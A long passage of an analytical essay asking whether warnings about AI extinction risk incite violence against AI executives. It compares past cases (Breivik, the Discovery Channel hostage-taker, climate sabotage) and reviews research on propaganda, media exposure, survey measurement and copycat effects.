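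The number of quotations is a poor measure of influence. Breivik reprinted Phillip Longman's article "The Return of Patriarchy" in full, and Longman spent three days reading the compendium to find out why. WYSO's *Norwegian Killer Breivik Quotes Writer; Writer Responds* (2011) reports that Longman found Breivik's world view very hard to pin down and ended by asking people to stay calm. Spencer's case is different, because Breivik told readers to read "essentially everything" Spencer had written about Islam.

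Spencer replied that he felt as the Beatles must have felt when they learned that Charles Manson had heard orders to kill in their songs. The Southern Poverty Law Center answered that only a deranged person could find such a message in vague lyrics, whereas Spencer had spent three decades trying to persuade people of exactly what Breivik came to believe. This is a good answer, because Manson made up the message he heard, while Breivik understood Spencer's warning correctly and drew his own conclusion about what to do.

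Pamela Geller, Spencer's ally, said that Breivik alone was responsible and that he had begun planning nine years earlier, before she started blogging. If that date is right, her blog didn't prompt his plan, though it could still have encouraged him while he prepared. But she was willing to believe that her opponents' words had provoked him. She wondered whether a blogger who had turned against the movement had made him "snap", and said that if anyone had incited him, it was "Islamic supremacists".

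According to The Week's *Did anti-Muslim U.S. bloggers inspire the Oslo massacre?*, Adam Serwer of *The Washington Post* thought the bloggers were not to blame, because individuals are responsible for their own terrorist acts. He thought the same rule meant the bloggers should stop blaming all Muslims for the acts of Islamist extremists.

Daniel Pipes, whom Breivik also cited, denied any responsibility. But in The Forward's *U.S. Critics of Islam Vow To Continue Activism After Oslo*, he called the attack "a warning sign" that views like his could conceivably lead to violence. He said this had never occurred to him before and that one has to be careful. Spencer and Geller told the same reporters that they would change nothing.

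Bawer found his own name in the compendium 22 times and called it chilling. He also wrote that he and others had predicted that extremists like Breivik would emerge if mainstream politicians kept ignoring the problems they associated with Islam. On that view, the massacre confirmed his warning and gave him no reason to reconsider how he had expressed it. He mainly feared that Breivik had damaged an urgent cause, and he later wrote a book accusing the left of using the murders to silence debate. The World Affairs Journal (2012) similarly complained that people who treated Breivik as sane could link him to every critic of Islam, though the Norwegian court did find him sane.

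A report republished by Jews for Justice for Palestinians as *The funds, links and groups that spread Islamophobia* concludes that the writers were not responsible for the attacks but had apparently helped to create Breivik's view of the world. It quotes Marc Sageman, a former CIA officer, who called their writings "the infrastructure from which Breivik emerged". The evidence roughly supports that conclusion, but it can't show whether Breivik would have carried out the attacks without Jihad Watch.

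Ian Buruma suggested in Project Syndicate that Breivik was in an odd way more rational than the writers on Islam he admired. They described a war for survival, and it makes little sense to think that such a war can be fought with words alone. A critic could say the same to anyone who warns of human extinction. But violence doesn't necessarily reduce a danger, however great it is, and according to Bawer, Breivik's violence harmed the cause it was meant to serve.

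### Daniel Quinn's *Ishmael* and the Discovery Channel

On 1 September 2010 James Lee took hostages at the headquarters of Discovery Communications in Silver Spring, Maryland. Police shot him dead after a standoff of almost four hours, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists (2010), and the hostages survived. Lee had published a list of demands, including that the Discovery Channel show daily programmes based on pages 207 to 212 of Quinn's novel *My Ishmael* and teach people to stop having "filthy human children".

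Of the four cases, James Lee's is the closest to an attack by a reader alarmed by writing about AI risk, because Quinn warned of catastrophe without calling for violence. In *Ishmael* (1992) and its sequels, a telepathic gorilla teaches human pupils that their civilisation is destroying the living world. Taylor's *The Roots of James Lee's Rage against Civilization* traces Quinn's argument that about 10,000 years ago, some societies began farming, grew enormous populations, and went on to destroy the peoples who lived by hunting and gathering. Quinn wanted humanity to reduce its numbers drastically and learn again from those older ways of life.

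In his novels, Daniel Quinn blamed a culture rather than particular people, and the reader probably shares that culture's way of life. Do the Math's *My Ishmael* (2025) explains that he objected to the usual story that humans settled down to farm, because only *some* humans did, and their culture then spread across the globe.

The evidence of how quickly the novels affected Lee is unusually good because other readers described it at the time. TheWrap's *The Origins of Discovery Channel Gunman James J. Lee* draws on messages from a forum for Quinn's readers in San Diego. In December 2006, about two weeks after a bookshop employee told Lee about *Ishmael*, a member described him as "wholly on board and working to save the world". Lee had already started a weekly discussion group. Soon he was paying for a project out of his inheritance and sending the members questionnaires about their plans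 to save the world.

Lee wrote that the books were what he had been seeking for "the better half of my life", according to the Washington Examiner's *Slain man was fringe environmental activist*. Nearly four years passed before he took hostages. In 2008 he protested outside Discovery's headquarters, threw cash into the air and spent ten days in jail. A court order to stay away from the building ran out two weeks before the standoff. The novels very probably gave him his cause and certainly gave him one of his demands, but his failure to persuade Discovery fits the timing of the violence better than his reading does.

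Quinn, then 75, seemed stunned. CBS News' *Daniel Quinn, Muse of Discovery Channel Suspect James Lee* reported that he told *The Washington Post* he had watched many readers "take off in odd directions", but never towards anything so catastrophic. Kehe writes in *"My Ishmael" by Daniel Quinn* that Quinn repudiated the violence, said Lee "had become a fanatic", and found it hard to see any connection with his book. Quinn's confusion is understandable, because the pages Lee cited are about people building on each other's inventions.

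A Catholic Exchange columnist did not believe Quinn, and wrote that people on the left keep calling for radical action and then pretend to be astonished when somebody takes them seriously. This is unfair to Quinn, since radically changing how people live is very different from holding a television company's staff hostage. But when readers asked how they could help save the world, he usually told them to do what they could, where they were. That advice is peaceful, though it may not satisfy a man who thinks the planet is dying.

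Taylor, a scholar of environmental movements, guessed the day after the standoff that Lee might have found a peaceful outlet if more people had seemed to listen. Yet Lee had already found a forum full of readers who supported him. Taylor also called Quinn's novels the most important influence on Lee's choices. But he couldn't know how important they were without knowing whether isolation or mental illness contributed, and he admitted that we may never know.

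Quinn kept his books in print. They had appeared in 25 languages, university teachers assigned them, and Taylor knew from decades of fieldwork that they had moved many people to environmental activism. Withdrawing them because of Lee would have taken them away from all those readers.

A violent reader could pick a target more easily from AI-risk writing than from Quinn's work. Quinn objected to 10,000 years of farming, and Lee had to decide for himself that a television channel was the place to fight it. AI-risk writers warn about something that a few famous companies are building now.

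### Warnings about the climate

If frightening people about the future were enough to make a noticeable share of them violent, warnings about climate change should have produced far more attackers than warnings about AI have. Scientists, politicians, teachers and film-makers have described the dangers of climate change to hundreds of millions of people over several decades. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries by Caroline Hickman and colleagues, 56 per cent agreed that "humanity is doomed".

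There is no well-documented case of a climate activist deliberately killing someone for the cause. The novelist John Lanchester wrote in 2007 that it was strange that climate activists had not turned to terrorism, given how strongly they felt. Since then, most illegal climate protest has consisted of blocking roads, occupying buildings and throwing soup at paintings. Some environmental protesters have fought the police, as in 2023 at Sainte-Soline in western France, where a demonstration against a farm reservoir left many injured on both sides.

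Sabotage is more common than attacks on people. In 2016 and 2017 Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya burned machinery and damaged valves along the Dakota Access oil pipeline in the American Midwest. They hurt nobody and received prison sentences of eight and six years, respectively. In December 2022 a crowd of activists broke into a cement works near Marseille and wrecked equipment. That year a leaderless campaign called the Tyre Extinguishers began letting the air out of SUV tyres, and it claims to have done so to thousands of vehicles in several countries.

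A few killers with other causes have drawn on environmental alarm. The gunman who murdered 23 people in El Paso, Texas, in 2019 gave his manifesto a title that echoed Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth*, and complained in it about pollution and waste. But he was a white nationalist who wrote mainly about Hispanic immigration. Lee is a better counterexample. According to the Washington Examiner, he told a local newspaper that Gore had inspired him. He praised the science in Gore's book but complained that it offered no real solutions, "as if changing a lightbulb" would make any difference. So climate warnings have helped to inspire some violent people, but very few for such a large audience.

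In *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of human ecology, argues that years of peaceful protest have failed to stop companies investing in fossil fuels. Despite its title, the book contains no instructions for blowing up a pipeline. Malm says that movements people now remember as peaceful, such as the American civil rights movement, also benefited from militants who made the moderates look reasonable. He wants activists to disable or destroy the machines that burn and carry fossil fuels, beginning with luxuries such as SUVs, until investors decide the risk is too high. He accepts that wrecking property is a kind of violence, but he rejects violence against people.

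It is hard to say how much sabotage Malm has caused. Reznicek and Montoya acted years before his book came out, and he discusses them in it. He also recounts letting down SUV tyres around Stockholm with some friends in 2007. The Tyre Extinguishers took up the same method a year after the book came out, so he may well have influenced them, but activists had plainly thought of sabotage without him.

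Any readers who acted on Malm's advice seem to have followed his rule against harming people. Several of Pierce's readers killed people, as Pierce wanted. This suggests that what an author tells readers about violence matters more than how badly he frightens them. But the difference could also come from the readers themselves, because Malm probably attracts people who already oppose killing and Pierce attracts many who don't.

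Fear of AI may also affect people differently from fear of climate change. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, the damage comes gradually, and a frightened person can join a large movement or vote for a party that promises to act. A person who expects AI to kill everyone within a few years has fewer companies to blame and fewer obvious things to do. AI-risk writing has reached fewer people over a shorter time, yet prosecutors already allege that one believer tried to kill an executive. One case is too few to tell whether people who fear AI are more likely to become violent than people who fear climate change, or whether Moreno-Gama is as much of an exception as Lee was.

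## What studies find about media exposure and violence

Researchers have compared larger groups of people because the biographies of a few attackers can't show whether a message made violence more likely. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who sees the message. Outside the laboratory, they look for accidents that determined who received it, such as a hill that blocked a radio signal. Since people in these studies didn't choose whether to receive the message, a difference in violence between the groups can't easily be explained by people already prone to violence seeking it out.

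Experiments almost always measure attitudes, because researchers can't ethically wait to see whether a volunteer attacks someone. Most of what is known about violent acts comes from natural experiments, in which chance determined who was exposed to a message. The difference matters because a message can change what people approve of without changing what they do, as suggested by McCauley and Moskalenko's two-pyramids model, which separates radical opinion from radical action.

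### Violent metaphors and aggressive people

In 2010 the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe ran three experiments to test whether violent metaphors in politics make people more favourable to violence against political leaders. Politicians use such metaphors when they promise to "fight" for jobs or declare "war" on drugs. Kalmoe, who published the results in 2014, showed people one of two versions of the same political advertisements, one with violent metaphors and one in plain language. In the plain version a candidate might say "I will work hard to get our economy back on track", according to Kalmoe's summary for Good Authority, a political science site.

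These were mild changes, such as replacing "work" with "fight" or "race" with "battle", and the advertisements did not target anyone. *Violent political rhetoric fuels violent attitudes* (Wadley, 2011) reports samples of 412 and 512 adults in two national surveys, and 384 college students in a third study.

The metaphors had no effect on the population as a whole, according to the politics blog Duck of Minerva. They raised support for violence among people who were already aggressive in everyday life, especially if they were young. In the second experiment, the metaphors affected only aggressive young adults. Kalmoe writes that the metaphors "multiply" support for political violence in aggressive people.

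Participants were randomly assigned to a version of the advertisement, so selection can't explain the difference. The weak point is the size of the groups. If a third of the 512 adults in the second study were aggressive and a third of those were young, that would leave about 57 people split between two versions, and a few unusual answers could shift the result. But Kalmoe found the effect on aggressive people in all three samples, which makes it less likely to be due to chance.

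Kalmoe measured only attitudes, and Wadley says the studies did not test whether violent behaviour became more likely. Kalmoe's studies also concern word choice. A writer who calls for a "war" on AI companies uses the kind of language he tested, but one who says calmly that AI may kill everyone does not.

### How surveys overstate support for violence

Surveys before 2022 suggested that 8 to 40 per cent of Americans supported political violence. If that were true, an alarming book about AI might reach millions of readers already inclined towards violence. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues argued in *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022) that much of this apparent support came from how researchers had asked about it.

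One problem was vague wording. A common question, which Kalmoe had developed with Lilliana Mason, asked how justified people felt it was for their own party to use "violence" to advance its goals. One person may have been thinking of a shove at a protest and another of murder.

The other problem was that some respondents don't read the questions. They were usually offered five answers, ranging from "not at all" to "a great deal", and researchers counted four of them as support for violence, so anyone who answered at random had an 80 per cent chance of being counted as a supporter. In the first of Westwood and colleagues' studies, 31 per cent of respondents failed a simple reading check. If all of those people had answered at random and nobody supported violence, researchers would still have measured support at about 25 per cent (0.31 × 0.8).

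Westwood and colleagues ran four survey experiments with 4,904 people in 2021. Participants read about a specific crime and said whether the suspect was justified, whether they supported him and whether he should face charges. To check that they had read the description, the researchers asked them to name the state where the crime had happened. The middle estimate from earlier research was that 18.5 per cent of people supported partisan violence. The equivalent figure in the new studies was 2.9 per cent, and nearly all participants wanted the attackers prosecuted. Westwood and colleagues calculate that, under generous assumptions, the true level of support was at most 6.86 per cent.

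In a published reply, Kalmoe and Mason object that violent views varied with the partisan context in both teams' tests, so politics matters as well as general aggressiveness. Their objection doesn't support the high estimates, but it is a fair reason not to assume that everyone who endorses violence in a survey answered carelessly. Westwood and colleagues' method is also limited, because they surveyed only Democrats and Republicans, and people who approve of murder may not admit it to a pollster.

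Even the low figure, about 2.9 per cent of American adults, is more than seven million people, whereas Westwood and colleagues cite 48 incidents of political violence in all of 2019. A message could add a million people to the seven million without visibly changing the number of attacks, or lead to several attacks without changing the survey result.

### Surveys about AI and its executives

More recent surveys also find little support for violence when they ask about specific acts. PRRI (2026), a research institute that polls Americans on religion and politics, found that 7 per cent would justify damaging or destroying property in protest. Six per cent would justify pushing or punching a political opponent, and 5 per cent would justify posting an opponent's address online so that people would harass the family. The Polarization Research Lab has surveyed 1,000 Americans every week since September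 2022 and has consistently found very little support for violence, according to More in Common's *Attitudes towards political violence in the United States*.

In a nationally representative 2022 survey of Americans, most people who endorsed political violence were unwilling to engage in it themselves, according to *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*.

Vaguer questions still produce higher figures. In a Marquette poll taken days after the activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, 15 per cent of Democrats and 12 per cent of independents agreed that Americans were justified in resorting to violence for political goals. PolitiFact quotes a specialist who warns that answers to such questions shift with the news. A survey taken just after the attack on Altman's home would have the same problem.

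In 2025 the Network Contagion Research Institute asked 1,264 Americans whether murdering Elon Musk, who runs xAI as well as Tesla and SpaceX, would be justified. This is the closest a survey has come to asking about violence against an AI executive. According to Gript, 31 per cent said it would be at least somewhat justified, compared with 38 per cent for President Trump. Among people left of centre, the figures were 48 per cent for Musk and 55 per cent for Trump, Fox News reported.

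Those numbers are startling, but they are little help in understanding AI's effects. The institute asked about Musk when he was working for Trump's government, and its report dealt with political violence and attacks on Teslas. Its sample also did not give every American a known chance of selection. "At least somewhat justified" combines weak and strong agreement, so inattentive answers could inflate the total in the way Westwood and colleagues describe. The 31 per cent estimate differs so much from the results for other named acts that it needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

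Pollsters have asked more often whether people trust AI executives. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a poll of more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, in which 69 per cent did not trust Altman to act responsibly on AI and 81 per cent did not trust Alex Karp of Palantir. The pollsters asked about trust, although the headline uses the word "hate". Someone who distrusts Altman can vote for regulation, which 40 per cent of respondents wanted.

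A good survey on this subject would describe a particular crime against an AI company, check that people had read the description, and ask the same questions about an oil company or a bank for comparison. None of these polls did that, so they can't show how many people would approve of an attack on an AI executive, let alone whether the number is rising.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

The best-known study linking a broadcast to killings concerns the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The radio station RTLM told its Hutu listeners that the Tutsi minority meant to destroy them, and urged them to kill Tutsi. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated how many more people took part in the violence because of the broadcasts.

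Yanagizawa-Drott calculated which Rwandan villages could receive RTLM and compared the numbers of people prosecuted there in the community courts that tried suspects after the genocide. Comparing listeners with non-listeners would not have isolated the station's effect, because people who already hated Tutsi probably preferred RTLM. Reception, however, depended partly on the hills. A ridge could block the signal to one of two villages at the same distance from a transmitter, and the villagers had not chosen where the ridge was.

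Villages with better reception had more people prosecuted, both militia members and ordinary civilians. Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10 per cent of the total, to the station. Reception in one village also increased militia violence in neighbouring villages, and he estimated that this spillover led to more militia violence than direct listening did.

The study measures acts of violence, but only indirectly, through prosecutions. A village might have had more prosecutions because its courts were stricter or more witnesses had survived. Yanagizawa-Drott also had to predict radio reception from maps, and people with a good signal may not have owned a radio or had it on.

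The political scientist Scott Straus had already questioned the popular belief that RTLM caused the genocide. In a 2007 article, he compared the station's range and the timing of its broadcasts with where and when the violence spread, and drew on interviews with 210 confessed perpetrators. Killing had started in places that the station hardly reached, and many of its most explicit calls for violence came after the killing was under way. The perpetrators mostly described being recruited face to face by officials, militiamen and neighbours. Straus concluded that radio had a marginal effect that depended on these other pressures.

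Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott agree more than summaries of their work usually suggest. If radio accounted for a tenth of the perpetrators, nine-tenths would have taken part without it, but 51,000 additional perpetrators is still a terrible number. Straus is more persuasive on why people joined because he asked them, although men in prison had reason to say they had followed orders. Yanagizawa-Drott better separates the station's influence from the hatred its listeners already felt.

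Both studies also describe killing that the state organised. People who joined in were obeying the authorities, and refusing could put them in danger. They could expect no punishment, whereas someone who attacks an AI company in San Francisco can expect prison.

### Facebook posts and attacks on refugees

In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied peacetime violence that no official had ordered. They examined more than 3,000 attacks on refugees in Germany, mostly from 2015 and 2016, ranging from vandalism of refugees' housing to arson and assault. They measured how many anti-refugee posts appeared each week on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, and how many people in each municipality used that page.

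In weeks with more anti-refugee posts, attacks on refugees rose more in places with many AfD Facebook users than in otherwise similar places with few. Existing hatred of refugees could explain part of this, because a town with more of it will have both more AfD followers and more attacks. News could explain the rest. For example, a crime by a refugee could anger those towns and prompt the posts at the same time.

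Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at weeks when Facebook or local internet service had a serious failure. These outages wouldn't have changed residents' prejudices, and people could still hear the news on television. During the outages, the extra attacks in towns with heavy Facebook use largely disappeared. This is good evidence that access to social media contributed to the violence and didn't simply reveal who was already hostile.

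How people used Facebook is less clear. An outage cuts off the party's posts, but it also stops users from messaging each other, boasting and arranging to meet. The posts may have persuaded people to hate refugees, or Facebook may have helped people who already hated refugees act together. The researchers also had to estimate local use from people whose locations they could find, and they had few major outages to study.

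*The New York Times* made an early version of the study famous in 2018, reporting that attacks were about 50 per cent more frequent where Facebook use was one standard deviation above the national average. Use at that level is higher than in roughly five in six places. The figure compares places, so it includes the effects of whatever else differed between them, though people often quote it as the effect of Facebook alone. The outages are much better evidence of Facebook's effect.

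### Violent films and quieter evenings

An exciting message can also coincide with less violence. In *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (2009), Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna compared cinema audiences in the United States from 1995 to 2004 with assaults reported to the police on the same days, and found fewer assaults when more people watched violent films. Audiences for violent films varied from weekend to weekend, mainly because of what the studios happened to release.

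Dahl and DellaVigna found that for every additional million people who watched a violent film, violent crime fell by 1.1 to 1.3 per cent between 6 p.m. and midnight that evening, and by even more between midnight and 6 a.m. They estimated that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend.

Their explanation starts with the audience. Violent films attract young men who are more likely than other people to get into fights. While those men are in the cinema they can't hit anyone, and afterwards they have drunk less than they would have in a bar. A survey of violent offenders' taste in films would have found the same link between violent men and violent films, and researchers might well have concluded from it that the films made the men dangerous.

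The comparison measures the combined effect of the films' content and of drawing people away from what they would otherwise have been doing. A film might therefore make some viewers more aggressive and still reduce assaults overall. Dahl and DellaVigna found no change in crime over the following three weeks, but their design couldn't detect effects that take years to develop. Action films also don't try to convince viewers that they are in danger.

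Time spent reading or campaigning about AI risk replaces time spent on something else. Frightened people who join a lawful protest group may spend less time with people who are a worse influence. No study shows that this happens, but no study shows that writing about AI risk increases attacks either, and people who assume it does often don't consider that it might also keep some readers away from worse influences.

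### What the review of radicalisation research found

The studies described so far concern very different messages, but a 2022 review pooled results from many experiments and surveys on whether various kinds of media exposure were associated with radical attitudes or behaviour. Michael Wolfowicz, Badi Hasisi and David Weisburd wrote it for the Campbell Collaboration, which produces systematic reviews in social policy.

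In the experiments, exposure had an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.03 to 0.19, so the true effect could be zero. If the true effect is 0.08, a random person from the exposed group would give a more radical answer than a random person from the other group about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if exposure had no effect. Among people with aggressive personalities, the effect was 0.13 and just distinguishable from zero. Kalmoe found a similar pattern.

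The surveys produced larger estimates. Radical behaviour had a correlation of 0.23 with coming across radical content online and 0.28 with actively looking for it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Watching television had almost no relationship with radical attitudes.

People who look for radical content were interested before they found it, so the correlation of 0.28 should not be read as the effect of the content. The near-zero result in the experiments suggests that this selection may account for a good part of the correlations. But the experiments usually tested a brief exposure on volunteers, and reading extremist posts every night for two years might have a much larger effect than seeing one advertisement. Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd considered the evidence low in quality and called for stronger study designs.

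The review covers radical content, which describes Pierce's novel much better than the 2023 statement on extinction. But the 52-in-100 figure still gives reason to doubt that reading one book can turn ordinary people into attackers.

### Copying earlier attacks

Moreno-Gama's remark about "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs" makes contagion from earlier attacks worth examining too.

In a 2015 paper, Sherry Towers and colleagues tested whether mass killings and school shootings in the United States prompt others. They had no information about what the killers had seen, so they checked whether the dates clustered, as they should if one killing prompts another. Their model assumes a steady background rate of killings plus a temporary rise after each one. In the best fit, the rise lasted about 13 days, and each mass killing by firearm prompted an average of at least 0.30 more, and each school shooting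 at least 0.22. Shootings with fewer deaths, which national reporters often ignore, did not cluster.

Taken literally, the first figure means that at least three in ten mass killings led to another. But dates can cluster for other reasons, such as the season, and it is hard to tell a weak cluster from chance. In 2021, James Alan Fox and colleagues modelled mass public shootings from 2000 to 2018 together with the amount of news coverage. Shootings strongly increased coverage, but coverage had little effect on the number of shootings soon afterwards, and the researchers found no sign of strong clustering. They studied a narrower set of crimes than Towers and colleagues did, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other, but the 0.30 figure is not an established fact.

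Neither method could detect slower imitation. If a boy studied a famous school shooting for two years before copying it, his attack would fall outside a 13-day window. Mangione's alleged crime took place 16 months before the attack on Altman's home, so these methods would also miss any influence it had on that attack.

The evidence on suicide is stronger. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2020) pooled studies that compared suicide rates before and after news reports. Suicides rose by 13 per cent (margin of error 8 to 18 per cent) in the weeks after reports of a celebrity's suicide. When the reports included the method, deaths by that method rose by 30 per cent. Each additional article of general reporting on suicide made practically no difference.

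Selection isn't much of a problem for this result, because the audience didn't choose when the celebrity would die. It is harder to tell how much of the rise came from the reports rather than the death itself, which fans would have heard about anyway. The larger rise in deaths by the reported method suggests that the details in the reports mattered.

Researchers can detect a 13 per cent rise in suicides because suicide is common, but they could not detect a similar rise in attacks on technology executives, which are rare. The pattern also concerns reports about what one person did, so it is stronger evidence about the effect of publicity given to an attacker than about the effect of a book that warns of a danger.

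Writers on AI sometimes use "contagion" more loosely. The Soufan Center (2026) writes that a contagion effect seems to have contributed to resistance to data centres, and cites a count of hundreds of local opposition groups in 42 American states by the end of 2025. Residents who organise against a data centre after hearing that another town stopped one are copying a lawful campaign. The number of such groups is not evidence that shootings spread in the same way.

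### Experiments on news about extinction from AI

The largest published experiments on extinction warnings are by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they tested whether such warnings make people care less about present problems such as bias and misinformation. They did not study violence, but they did test how warnings affect readers.

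Researchers recruited 10,800 people online for three studies in 2024, mostly in the United States, with 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned each person to see five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

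The extinction headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the increase was 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale it was 0.31, but this was not statistically reliable after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and people considered those harms more likely than extinction whichever headlines they had read.

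Reading five headlines raised readers' average score by about a quarter of a point, at least for a few minutes. This is evidence that warnings change beliefs. But the comparison group saw no headlines, so some of the rise could come from reading alarming news of any kind about AI. Following the subject for months is also very different from reading five headlines in a paid survey.

Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three studies. They asked about support for regulation and feelings towards AI, and the outcome closest to an action was signing a petition. They did not ask about hostility to the people who build AI, approval of violence or willingness to commit it.

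*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a smaller study of opinions before and after an event at Harvard University. One question repeated the 2023 statement on extinction. In an earlier national poll, 70 per cent of American voters had agreed with that statement, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a separate survey. Agreeing that a risk should be a global priority is a mild opinion, far from approving of an attack. People at such events have usually chosen to attend, so even a large change in their views might not occur in other people.

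GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) quotes a 2026 academic article that found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. This is the most directly relevant new result, but it is a correlation. GNET presents it as one reason to monitor hostile content about technology online.

Selection could produce this association, as could a third factor, such as distrust of every institution, that makes people both fear technology and approve of violence. Careless survey answers could also strengthen it. Westwood and colleagues found that inattentive respondents had inflated the links between support for violence and other traits by a factor of four. A "robust" result is usually one that holds when the statistical model changes, which doesn't show which way the influence runs.

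None of these studies of AI or technology measured violent acts, and none of the experiments measured support for violence, so the research doesn't show whether extinction warnings cause attacks. Fear of AI is also far too common to identify dangerous people. Almost three in four Americans think AI could threaten human survival, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

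### Why a count of attacks can't settle it yet

Without a better study, many writers count the attacks. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal published at West Point, suggests that an older pattern of violence against new technology "may be beginning to recur", citing two incidents in April 2026. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, goes further, writing that the trend towards such violence "is accelerating". She describes three incidents from that spring: the shooting at Gibson's house, the attack on Altman's home and an alleged plot to attack a fight at the White House with drones.

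Three incidents in a few months look like a trend, but chance can easily produce them. Suppose attacks happen independently of each other, and that on average one takes place in each period of a given length. The Poisson formula then gives the chance of seeing any particular number *k*:

P(*k*) = e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!

Here λ is the average number expected, *k*! means *k* multiplied by every smaller whole number down to 1, and e is about 2.718. With an average of one attack per period, the chance of no attacks is 0.368, of one is also 0.368, and of two is 0.184. These add up to 0.920, so about 8 per cent of periods will have three or more attacks even though the average hasn't changed.

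| Attacks in the period | Chance if one is expected | Chance if two are expected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 14% |
| One | 37% | 27% |
| Two | 18% | 27% |
| Three or more | 8% | 32% |

The last column shows what would happen if the danger had doubled. Three or more attacks would then be four times as likely, so seeing three is some evidence of a rise, though it could happen without one. Even if the danger had doubled, there would be fewer than three attacks two-thirds of the time, and people might wrongly conclude that it hadn't risen.

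The 8 per cent figure also overstates the evidence for a trend, because it applies to a period chosen in advance, whereas in practice writers notice a cluster and then start counting. Over ten periods with the same average of one attack, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one will contain three or more. The expected number is itself a guess because, as Lubrano points out, there is no comprehensive database of earlier attacks. If the average was really two attacks per period, a period with three or more would be unremarkable.

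The count also depends on which cases are included. In the White House case, Abrams writes that one suspect had allegedly been in contact with a group that complained about data centres using up water, among other grievances. That is a weak reason to call the plot anti-technology violence. Without that case the count falls to two, and when one attack is expected, the chance of two or more is 26 per cent. Only one of the three attackers allegedly gave extinction as his reason.

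Larger counts would be much more informative. If researchers had good reason to expect ten attacks in a period and recorded 20, the chance of a count that high would be about 0.3 per cent if the underlying rate had not changed.

Researchers could count threats, which are far more numerous than attacks, but a rise in threats wouldn't necessarily mean that more people were preparing an attack. It could come from a few very active accounts. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* notes that threats were only a small fraction of the online discussion of data centres, and that analysts can't treat a hostile comment as evidence of planning.

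### From hate propaganda to warnings about AI

The strongest evidence that a message can increase violence comes from studies of propaganda against a group of people. RTLM and the AfD's Facebook page both presented a minority as a danger. RTLM also told listeners to kill, and sometimes where to find victims. Its broadcasts covered every row of the dam example, while most AI-risk writing stays in the first row or two, so Yanagizawa-Drott's 10 per cent can't be an estimate of that writing's effect.

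The circumstances also differ from those of an attack on an AI executive. Rwandan killers lived among their victims and joined in with neighbours in front of officials. Germans who attacked refugees could find a refugee shelter in most towns, and often only broke a window. There are few AI executives, they live far from most readers, and many have guards. A message that can get a group of men to vandalise a nearby building may not be enough to make one man travel across the country to commit murder.

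However, hate propaganda and extinction warnings both claim that somebody's actions will get you and your family killed. RTLM relied heavily on this claim, and Susan Benesch regards a claim of mortal threat as one of the marks of dangerous speech because it makes violence look like self-defence. Fear may therefore have helped make RTLM effective, but the study of the hills can't show how much it contributed, because the broadcasts combined fear, hatred and orders in every village that received them. If the orders caused most of RTLM's effect, an honest warning without them might have almost no effect on violence, but if fear was the main cause, AI-risk writing deserves more suspicion than its peaceful wording suggests.

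Two other findings apply more directly to AI, because they depend less on the subject of the message. In Kalmoe's experiments and the Campbell review, messages had a larger effect on people who were already aggressive, so a book could have almost no average effect on its readers and still affect a few of them. The suicide studies suggest that detailed publicity about an act can lead some vulnerable people to copy it. That is a stronger reason for reporters to be careful about how they describe an attack on an AI company than for writers to avoid saying that AI is dangerous.

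A fairly inexpensive experiment could separate the effects of fear from those of blame. Researchers could give several thousand people different versions of an article about extinction risk. One would contain only the warning, another would add that named companies were knowingly causing the danger, and a third would add what readers could lawfully do about it. A comparison group would read an equally gloomy article about another threat, such as an asteroid. Participants would then judge a specific crime against an AI company, with a reading check like the one Westwood and colleagues used. The experiment would still measure attitudes rather than behaviour, and would need a large enough sample to analyse aggressive readers separately. But it would show whether the warning alone makes anyone more favourable to violence, which neither the radio study nor the headlines experiment could test.

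## Whether belief in an extinction risk justifies violence

Some critics of AI-risk writing argue that anyone who really believes AI will kill everyone ought to accept violence against the people building it. This is a claim about what the belief justifies, so no study of readers could test it. If the critics are right, writers who warn of extinction but condemn attacks are contradicting themselves, and a reader who attacks an AI company is only being more consistent than those writers.

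### Who makes the charge

Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advises the White House on AI, wrote on X on 12 April 2026 that "doomers", an unfriendly name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, should take a serious look at what they had "helped incite", and that condemning the attack on Altman's home wasn't enough. He posted this two days after the attack and a day before prosecutors filed their account of the evidence. In *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world*, Feiner quotes him calling the attack "the logical outcome of 'If we build it everyone dies'", a slight misquotation of the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

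According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), some X users replied that AI executives had often said the technology could cause disaster. Altman signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. If taking the danger seriously were enough to justify violence, he would have to approve of attacks on his own company.

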